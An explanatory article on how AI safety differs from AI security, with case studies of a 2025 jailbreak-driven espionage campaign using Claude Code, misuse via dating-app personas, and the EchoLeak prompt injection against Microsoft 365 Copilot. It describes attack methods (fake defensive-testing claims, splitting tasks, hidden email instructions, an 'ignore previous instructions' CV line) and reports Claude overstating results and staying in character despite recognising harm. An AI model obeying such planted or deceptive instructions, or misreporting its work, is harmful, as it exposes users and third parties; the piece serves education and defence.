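# AI safety as protecting the world from a system, AI security as protecting the system from the world

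## What the distinction says and where it comes from

AI safety and AI security are fields of research and engineering that try to prevent harm involving artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry about what AI systems do to people and society, from a self-driving car that misjudges a crossing to a very capable program its developers can no longer control. AI security grew out of computer security, and its practitioners worry about attackers who steal an AI system, corrupt it or use it for their own purposes. The fields overlap, and their members disagree about where the boundary lies.

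The directional distinction is a common way to tell AI safety and AI security apart. Safety is about harm from the system to its environment, meaning everything outside the system, such as users, bystanders and other software, while security is about harm from the environment to the system.

If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her, the system has harmed the world even though nobody attacked the car, and almost everyone would call this a safety problem. If a thief breaks into a company's servers and copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which for practical purposes are the model itself), someone in the outside world has done something to the system, so this is a security problem.

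Even the theft of a model's weights counts as harm to the system only if the secrecy of the weights is part of the system's good condition. The thief leaves the original file where it was, and the model goes on answering questions as before. The company loses its exclusive hold on something that cost a great deal to make, but the company is arguably not part of the system. Security engineers do treat secrecy as part of a system's good condition, and their vocabulary makes this easy.

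### Hazards and boundaries, assets and threats

Safety and security have separate technical traditions. In *Critical System Properties*, a survey for NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory, Rushby (1993) described safety engineering and computer security as distinct approaches with their own concepts and mechanisms, and noted that engineers were still debating how the two properties relate.

Safety engineers start from accidents, which Rushby defines as unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment. The word "unplanned" matters because safety engineers also work on weapons, and a missile that destroys its target causes harm without being a safety failure. Even this basic notion of safety therefore depends partly on what people intend.

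An accident usually depends on circumstances that the engineer cannot control, so safety work focuses on the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. In Rushby's example, an air traffic control system is meant to prevent mid-air collisions. A collision requires more than proximity, since the pilots must also fail to notice each other or fail to swerve. The system cannot keep pilots alert, but it can keep planes apart, so the hazard is two planes closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) similarly defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when it coincides with the worst conditions in the environment.

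The pilots also illustrate the idea of a system boundary, which separates what counts as part of a system from its environment. Pilot skill is outside the air traffic control system but inside the larger air transportation system, which can influence it through training and testing rules. Neither boundary is the true one, but an engineer has to choose one before saying which system is responsible for the hazard of a sleepy pilot.

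Three decades later Rushby returned to the point with Robin Bloomfield, another specialist in safety-critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that it makes sense to talk about safety only for a mechanism together with its environment. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. They also warn that engineers cause failures when they draw a system's boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or "the algorithm", and leave out the people who operate and use the service, who can do damage through malice or ordinary error.

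Engineers can draw the boundary of an AI product in many places. One may draw it around the model alone, another around the model plus the filters and the company that runs them. Many products are now agents, AI models that can take actions such as sending email or running code by calling outside software, known as tools. Suppose somebody has tampered with an agent's email tool. If the boundary is around the model, the tool belongs to the environment and the harm comes from outside. If the boundary is around the whole product, one part of the system is harming another, a case the directional distinction doesn't cover.

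Security engineers begin with the asset, which is anything of value they are trying to protect, such as data, model weights, or a running service. A threat is a possible hostile action against an asset. An adversary is someone or something, including a program, that deliberately acts against the interests of the system's owner or users.

Protecting an asset, by the standard definition, means preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. In *此安全非彼安全*, a proposal for how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", Zhao (2026) points out that the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as the preservation of these properties. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can read something. An attacker breaches it by questioning a model until it reproduces private passages from its training data. Integrity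 means that nobody alters something without permission. An attacker violates it through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Availability means that those entitled to a service can get it. Rushby's crude example is a program that stops everyone else's work by refusing to give up the processor or taking all the disk space. Similarly, an attacker could flood an AI company's service with requests until paying customers get no answers.

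Confidentiality, integrity and availability can all fail without an adversary. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) includes a railway's announcement that it could not run any trains that day because the IT system that produces up-to-date schedules for trains and staff had failed. This was a loss of availability, and the railway described it only as a failure.

### How engineers came to divide the words by direction

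*On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992), an early attempt to distinguish the two terms, separated them by causal structure (how a failure leads to a loss) and degree of harm rather than by direction. The failure of a safety-critical system can cause harm directly, as when a faulty brake injures people, whereas the failure of a security-critical system lets someone else cause harm, as when a faulty lock lets a burglar in.

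A 2006 paper by Line and colleagues clearly states the directional version, defining safety as the system's inability to affect its environment in an undesirable way and security as the environment's inability to affect the system in such a way. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, report almost the same pair as one of the two main distinctions in the academic literature. In their wording, safety is the ability of the system not to harm the environment, and security is the ability of the environment not to harm the system. Read literally, this makes security a property of the environment, including any attackers. Engineers can seldom change the environment, so they change the system to make attacks from outside fail. The definition is therefore best read as describing where harm would start and what it would affect.

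The other main distinction that Bieder and Pettersen Gould report is intent, with safety concerning accidental harm and security concerning deliberate harm. People often use both criteria without noticing that they are different. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) set out to make the difference visible in *The SEMA referential framework*. They reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" and sorted them along two axes, System against Environment and Malicious against Accidental, which give the framework its name. They then mapped how three sectors (the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) use the terms, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between them.

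Electrical grid engineers use "security" to mean the network's ability to withstand a sudden disturbance, such as the loss of a transmission line in a storm. This usage depends on the direction of harm, from the environment to the system, and not on intent. A computer security specialist in a meeting with grid engineers would hear the word and start asking about attackers. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet wrote for people who protect critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to specify one system together. They argued that such misunderstandings slow down design and leave some risks uncovered.

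Bloomfield and Rushby give the shortest statement of the directional distinction. Safety, in what they call the classical sense, is the possibly harmful impact of the system on its environment, and security is the "harmful impact of the environment on the system". They included these definitions in a digression on terminology because they had noticed that AI researchers use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms.

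The distinction does not depend on malice. Bloomfield and Rushby ask safety analysts to consider harm that begins with faults inside the system, such as a model's confident false statements, and harm that begins in the environment, for instance with "rogue users". So on their account, if a criminal gets an AI system to produce something that injures a third party, the injury is a safety matter rather than a security one, whatever the criminal's purpose.

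Zhao repeats the formula with approval and adds that it is not a complete definition. He also observes that safety and security are not independent, since a security event can turn into a safety accident. If a cyberattack disables a train's brakes, for example, harm passes from the environment into the system and then, when the train crashes, back out into the environment. A safety measure can also create a security weakness. An emergency maintenance password lets an engineer reach the equipment quickly when something goes wrong, but an intruder can use it too.

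### The distinction enters AI

By the early 2020s, AI researchers had inherited the words "safety" and "security" along with several incompatible ways of using them. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes these disagreements. In an influential 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues treated AI safety mostly as a problem of accidents and security as a neighbouring field. Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems under safety in 2021, while some in the security community treated safety as part of AI security. Research funders also separated the two. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks under a separate programme.

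Qi and colleagues, from universities and companies such as IBM and NVIDIA, thought the confusion caused practical problems. Suppose some academics campaign for "AI safety" regulation and include security in the phrase without saying so. Policymakers who are used to keeping the words apart may then write rules on safety in the narrow sense and unintentionally leave out protection against attackers. Qi and colleagues proposed a reference framework based on the directional distinction. Safety objectives concern the harm that a system might inflict on the external environment, and security objectives concern protecting the system against "harm and exploitation from malicious external actors".

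Their examples of safety problems are the car that hits a pedestrian, toxic or biased output, misleading information and, in the longer term, rogue AI systems beyond human control. Their security examples are poisoned training data, inputs crafted to make a model give wrong answers, and leaks of sensitive training data.

Their definition of security is narrower than Bloomfield and Rushby's. The word "malicious" makes intent part of the definition, so a storm that knocks out a data centre no longer counts. The word "external" makes it hard to classify insiders, such as an employee who copies the weights, whereas Zhao's definition covers both internal and external threats. In their main historical example, nuclear power, safety and security differ only by intent. Nuclear safety is about preventing accidents, and nuclear security is about stopping malicious actors from causing harm. A saboteur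 who releases radiation harms the environment through the plant, which would be a safety matter under the directional distinction.

Qi and colleagues do treat the presence of an adversary as a further dimension of their framework, separate from what each field protects. They also describe how a security failure can lead to a safety failure. An adversary compromises some property of an AI system, which may then behave abnormally, and that behaviour may harm users or others around it. They conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. "Often" is accurate, since no one had attacked the car that hit the pedestrian in the first example.

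### Two axes and four cells

If direction and intent are separate questions, a harmful event can answer them in four combinations. The table gives one AI example for each.

| | Nobody intends harm | Someone intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm from system to environment** | A self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her | A fraudster has a chatbot write letters that cheat pensioners out of their savings |
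| **Harm from environment to system** | A storm cuts the power to a data centre and a chatbot goes offline | A thief copies a model's weights |

Under both criteria, the pedestrian is a safety case and the stolen weights are a security case. People use these examples to explain the difference, which may be why the criteria seem interchangeable.

In the other two cells, direction and intent give different answers. The fraudster did nothing to the chatbot, which worked as it always does, and the harm fell on the pensioners. That makes the case safety if we classify by direction, but security if we classify by intent, because a person set out to do harm. The storm is a security case by direction and a safety case by intent. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* shows how natural it can be to classify by intent. It defines safety as controlling recognised hazards, chiefly "environmental conditions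 or human error", and reserves security for attacks by an intelligent adversary. Many companies would call the storm neither, and leave it to whoever keeps the servers running.

So the cells do not divide cleanly into two fields. AI safety would cover the top row if it were defined by direction, and the left-hand column if it were defined by intent. These two definitions of safety share only the pedestrian case, and the corresponding definitions of AI security share only the thief. People who disagree about whether fraud by chatbot "is really" a safety problem may agree on all the facts of the case.

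The table also simplifies reality. Qi and colleagues admit that there is a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use, because some people give AI systems provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in this way in 2016. The table has no row for a system that harms itself, a possibility that some authors add to the system and environment axis, according to Bieder and Pettersen Gould.

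### Four questions for any incident

A label such as "safety incident" can hide which criterion somebody applied. Asking four separate questions about a case is more informative.

1. Which way did the harm travel? The answer requires a decision about the system boundary, and it may have two parts, as with the train whose brakes an attacker disabled.
2. Was anyone hostile, and to whom? The fraudster was hostile to the pensioners. He had no quarrel with the chatbot, and he may have been a paying customer of the company that runs it.
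3. Which property of the system failed? Sometimes it is confidentiality, integrity or availability. The car that hit the pedestrian may have leaked no data, suffered no tampering and never gone offline, and in that case the property that failed lies outside the triad.
4. What kind of repair worked? Developers might retrain the model, take away some of its permissions, close a route into the server or change a procedure for the staff. If the cases that people call safety and the cases that they call security turn out to need the same repairs, the choice of word matters less than the people arguing over it suppose.

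## A user turns the model on others: jailbreaks and the 2025 espionage campaign

The fraudster who cheated pensioners asked the chatbot for nothing unusual. Other people who want to misuse a model (use a working AI system to harm others) first have to get past its guardrails, the training or filtering meant to stop it from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets the model to ignore its guardrails. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants instructions in material that the system reads.

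Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* why guardrails are unreliable. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Both have to cope with free-form text, which is hard to check against a policy, and the same model may respond differently to the same request on different days. A user who meets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Researchers have got a variety of models to answer forbidden requests by putting the requests into verse.

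### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity by some of its users. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), these users belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

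The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run them on a computer. They built a framework around it that divided an attack into small jobs for several copies of the model. After a human entered a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in and decided what to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

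Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of job. The operators got its cooperation by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. They changed nothing inside the model. Anthropic's shorter account, posted with the report, calls this jailbreaking. The full report compares it to "social engineering", the security trade's term for tricking people into giving access.

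Claude also frequently overstated its findings to the operators, giving them passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so humans had to check the results.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have accessed their systems. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported further doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools would have done as well.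 Tiffany Saade of Cisco thought it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model, and suspected that they wanted to be seen.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately. He conceded that building the framework took a lot of human work, but thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without it. He cited several grounds for the attribution: overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the operators' nine-to-six working hours and free weekends. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

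Only Anthropic and its chosen partners can inspect the records behind the attribution and the 80 to 90 per cent figure. This seriously limits anyone trying to measure how autonomous AI hacking has become. It matters less for classifying the case, since none of these critics disputed that users had misled Claude and then used it against outsiders.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents a similar operation better. An actor called GTG-20006, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rewrote it until it went undetected. This time Anthropic published indicators and named the malware.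 It also noted that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. Outsiders can therefore check part of the account, but Anthropic is still the only source for Claude's role.

### Harm that goes in and comes out again

The directional distinction applies to the GTG-1002 campaign only if the campaign is split into two parts. Getting past Claude's guardrail was a security problem, and Claude's break-ins to other people's networks were a safety problem. The same split applies to the train whose brakes a hacker disables.

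But the hacker leaves the train with brakes that don't work. When the operators of GTG-1002 ended a session, the next customer got the same Claude with the same guardrails. The only failure was in the model's behaviour towards the operators, who got what they wanted. We can call this harm to the system only if the guardrail is itself an asset, much as the secrecy of the weights is.

Whether this intrusion is a safety failure or a security failure also depends on which system we mean. For the security staff of a company that GTG-1002 broke into, it was an ordinary security breach in which an outsider got into their network and copied their data, and Claude was part of the outside world. If the system is Claude, the same intrusion is a safety failure, because the system harmed the world.

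Rescorla avoids the split by sorting cases by intent, so one malicious party makes all of GTG-1002 a security matter. He admits that the line can be blurry. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and honest users learn to try again with a more insistent prompt, perhaps saying that they will lose their jobs otherwise. Their prompts may look exactly like jailbreaks.

### Whether a guardrail is worth defending for its own sake

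Critics of jailbreak research often cite the user who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. They say the answer is inappropriate but too naive and impractical to put anyone in more danger. In their view, a jailbreak that causes no harm in the world is not a safety problem.

Qi and colleagues accepted in 2024 that jailbroken models posed moderate hazards. But they argued that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure whatever happens afterwards. Researchers can study the contest between attacks on guardrails and defences against them in its own right, and what they learn will be useful when models become powerful enough for the output to matter.

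The two positions, as stated, are compatible. The critics deny that there is a safety problem, Qi and colleagues assert that there is a security problem, and a system can have one without the other. The two sides disagree about whether the work is worth doing before anyone gets hurt. Qi and colleagues' case for doing it depends on a forecast that models will keep improving. If models had stopped improving in 2024, researchers would have been securing systems that could do little harm.

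Guardrails are also hard to value apart from the harm they prevent. Rescorla mentions that some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. If breaking a guardrail is always a security failure, then a user who gets round that refusal and learns some history has caused one. A security failure in this sense means only that someone has defeated the developer's wishes, and whether that is bad depends on what the guardrail was for.

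On testing guardrails, Qi and colleagues make the stronger point that accidents follow rough probabilities, while an attacker looks for the worst case. A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a million attempts may happen every time for someone who knows how to cause it. Failing against a determined attacker therefore doesn't prove that a guardrail is useless, since it can still do a good job of reducing accidental harm.

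The critics' factual premise has become harder to defend since then, at least for hacking. In 2024 a jailbroken chatbot produced text that somebody had to act on, whereas in GTG-1002 the model carried out the intrusions itself. Rescorla judged in July 2026 that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one French-speaking activist who used Claude and stolen access keys to get inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. The evidence is less clear for biology. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance for current ones. This is not evidence of harm, and Anthropic does not claim that its cases show an imminent biological threat.

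The critics now have a better argument, which is that attackers can get the same output elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without the developer's filters. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals with little loss of ability, and uncensored versions already circulate. Rescorla concludes that guardrails on hosted models are "modestly effective", and that at best they force well-funded attackers to use open models that are slightly behind the leading ones.

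Two of Anthropic's biological cases give different impressions of how much its safeguards help. In one, its filters confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical. In the other, a platform serving virologists automatically passed the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, although it also reports where they failed. A guardrail is probably about as valuable as the guarded model's lead over the best alternative an attacker can find. In 2024 that value was often very small, because even the leading models were not much use to an attacker. It is now considerable for some tasks, but it shrinks whenever somebody releases a better open model.

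### Misuse without a jailbreak

Some people can misuse models without tricking them. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps. The apps promised real humans, and customers paid to keep talking. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas conversed with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single conversation. In a small number of sampled conversations, some with people who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

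The studio had defeated an access control by using resellers to get round Anthropic's ban on customers in China, but it didn't have to defeat a guardrail. A consultant in Mali likewise used Claude as his software engineer while he built a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. He had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic says that all the surveillance operators it caught had tried to evade its detection, but in this case it describes Claude doing software design. Anthropic's biological filter did little to stop toxin researchers on a state programme either. The filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were redesigning molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

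Under the directional distinction, all of this counts as safety, as does the fraud against the pensioners. That is consistent, but it leaves hostile, adaptable users to a discipline that developed around accidents. We could call it security if the asset being protected is the developer's control over what people do with its model, but then any breach of the terms of service would be a security incident, even one that hurt no one. Or we could say that the public is what needs securing, but then the protected system would no longer be the AI product. NIST, the US standards institute, already counts misuse among an attacker's possible aims, and the UK's AI Security Institute includes it in its remit.

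The four questions show that the two kinds of misuse have little in common until the repair begins, after which they share a great deal.

| | GTG-1002 | The dating apps |
|---|---|---|
| **Which way did the harm travel?** | From the operators into Claude, then out to the organisations they attacked | Outwards only, to the people using the apps |
| **Who was hostile, and to whom?** | The operators, to their targets; Anthropic was an obstacle | The studio, to its own customers |
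| **Which property failed?** | The guardrail, then the confidentiality of the victims' data | None of the triad in Claude |
| **What repair did Anthropic make?** | It banned accounts and improved its detection of cyberattacks | It banned accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies, Apple and Google |

A jailbreak gives developers a failure to train against. When each request is harmless on its own, they instead have to find out who is asking and what the requests could accomplish together. Anthropic concluded from the biological cases that filters cannot reliably identify intent, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

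Bans have limited effect. The people behind the virology platform returned within days of losing their accounts. In Mali, the ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the surveillance platform was already running on local machines with a different model.

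## An email hijacks an assistant: EchoLeak and indirect prompt injection

In the misuse cases above, the person instructing Claude meant harm. Banning accounts does not help when the user is innocent and the harmful instructions come from someone else. On 11 June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

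### From a stranger's email to the company's files

In the attack that Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), an outsider sends an employee an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot scans the employee's mail in the background and finds the message without anyone's help. It then follows the instructions, searches the company's internal files and exposes sensitive material to the outsider. It also conceals where the instructions came from, so the employee cannot trace what happened. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Copilot could reach emails, Teams conversations, and documents in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint storage.

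Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Aim said it was the first against an AI agent, though only the missing click was new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email got the assistant to collect private data from the inbox, but the user still had to click a link before any data left. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

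Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. It finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim held back its findings until June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was very slow for such a flaw. He said this was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

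No one is known to have been harmed. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Three days after the disclosure, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders would need Microsoft's logs to confirm this. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done, and Aim, which sells protection for AI agents, had some interest in making it sound alarming.

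Microsoft scored the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in the flaw's public record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces. Microsoft and NIST agree that the attack is easy, that it needs no special access or action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft also sees a small loss of integrity, where NIST sees none. Part of the gap between the scores comes from a disagreement about "scope", which changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect things beyond that component's authority. Microsoft says this flaw changed the scope, and NIST disagrees.

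### Instructions and data in one stream

When a user asks Copilot to summarise a document, the request is an instruction and the document is data. Rescorla explains that the user provides these separately, but the model receives them as effectively a single stream of input. Developers put markers between the instruction and the data, but these do not reliably prevent the model from confusing the two.

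The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a longer explanation, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, points out that a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Nothing in that process distinguishes commands from material to work on. He gives the example of a recruitment system in which a model scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview, the model may do so. People have already tried this on academic reviewers. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 18 papers on a preprint site, though it is unclear whether they worked.

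Gruss gave the same explanation for EchoLeak. He told Goldman that agents' basic design flaw is using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

Many security engineers think they have seen this problem before in SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old way of attacking databases. Someone types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. There too, software treats data as instructions. Engineers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can never run what the visitor typed. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and David C says it is now rare on websites.

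He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers have a boundary to enforce, but a language model has no such boundary. Developers can train a model to put its instructions first, label outside material as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. All these techniques try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and scanning is especially weak because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak still reflects the older way of thinking, since it filed the flaw under a category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in text it passes on. In a database query the special elements are particular characters, but in a prompt any sentence might work as a command.

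### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C suggests borrowing a different idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone uses to do what he isn't authorized to do himself. Suppose a company's print server can read every file, while a junior employee is not allowed to open the payroll file. He asks the server to print it. The server checks only its own permission to read the file, then prints everyone's salary. Nobody stole a password or altered the server. Engineers can fix this by making the server check the permissions of the person asking.

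Like the print server, Copilot had access to files that the outsider did not, in this case through the employee's permissions. But checking the permissions of the person asking doesn't fix the problem here, because that requires knowing who is asking, and a model that receives everything in one stream cannot reliably tell its user's request from a request inside an email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He expects that developers can make the attack rarer and less damaging, but will probably never get rid of it the way they did with SQL injection.

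If the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, engineers can at least limit what it can do when that happens. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing information from some party has only that party's privileges. A stranger has no right to search the company's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't either. Willison also calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three should prevent the theft. Amazon removed the third from its business assistant, Q, by stopping it from displaying links that could have carried data to an attacker.

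Such rules make assistants less useful. If Copilot loses access to the price list whenever it opens a customer's email, it can't draft a quote for that customer. The rules also restrict only what the model does through other software. As Rescorla notes, they don't help against a planted request for a good review. The recruiter has the same problem, because a model needs no special privileges to give a weak candidate a high score.

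### How often the attack works

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, so the practical concern is how often attacks succeed. That depends on the model, its task, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports the largest public test described here. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests a general weakness in how these models follow instructions.

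Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a recurring competition of this kind. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI institutes and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants try to make models leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic also publishes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

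*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the benchmark figures for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own model performs best, but the gap is large. The technology news site VentureBeat reports tests from the system cards of two earlier Claude models. Where the table lists more than one attempt, the percentage is the chance that at least one succeeds.

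| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
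| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |

Resistance to prompt injection has improved most in browsers. Professional testers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, and succeeded about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a company that connects the model to its own tools can't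 assume it will do as well. The coding figures look worse for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, so a change from one system card to the next isn't good evidence of a trend.

Even the same model can score very differently from one test to another. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the public competition. Against what The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong" attacks from Gray Swan, it failed 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured 63 per cent suggests that some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others get through quickly.

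An attacker with an email list can make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, sending one message to each of ten thousand assistants would produce about twenty successes, assuming that the attacks were as good as the benchmark's and the assistants as well defended as Opus 5. Gray Swan combines the two approaches that Qi and colleagues contrast. It uses skilled attackers, as security researchers do, and reports an average, as people working on accidents do. For a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its mail, that average is more useful than a verdict of "broken", because "broken" would apply to every model in the competition.

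### Which field the leak belongs to

If the system is Copilot, an EchoLeak attack goes from the environment into the system and back out. A stranger's email enters Copilot and takes control of it, and Copilot then leaks the company's files. The takeover can count as a security failure, and the company's loss as a safety failure.

Qi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a security failure leads to a safety failure. They assign the origin of the chain to security and the harm to the system's environment to safety, which offers a way to divide such cases between the two fields. This sensibly explains why people could call the EchoLeak flaw critical when nobody had lost any data, because the security failure was real but the chain stopped before it caused harm.

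But their own taxonomy also puts the leak under security. One of their examples of lost confidentiality is a 2024 demonstration that indirect prompt injection could make Amazon's Q expose a user's chat history to an attacker. They also list prompt injection under integrity, because the attacker manipulates what the model produces, and under availability, because a planted instruction can make a model ignore its actual task. So when a hijacked assistant leaks private data, the leak is a confidentiality failure under their taxonomy, even though its causal chain makes it a safety harm.

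Whether EchoLeak is a failure of safety or of security depends on the system boundary. If the system is Copilot alone, the company's files are part of the environment, and their loss is harm that the system does to the world. If the system is the company's whole Microsoft 365 account, the files are inside it, and their loss is only a security failure, because an outsider stole data from the system. Microsoft and NIST's disagreement over scope was about a related question.

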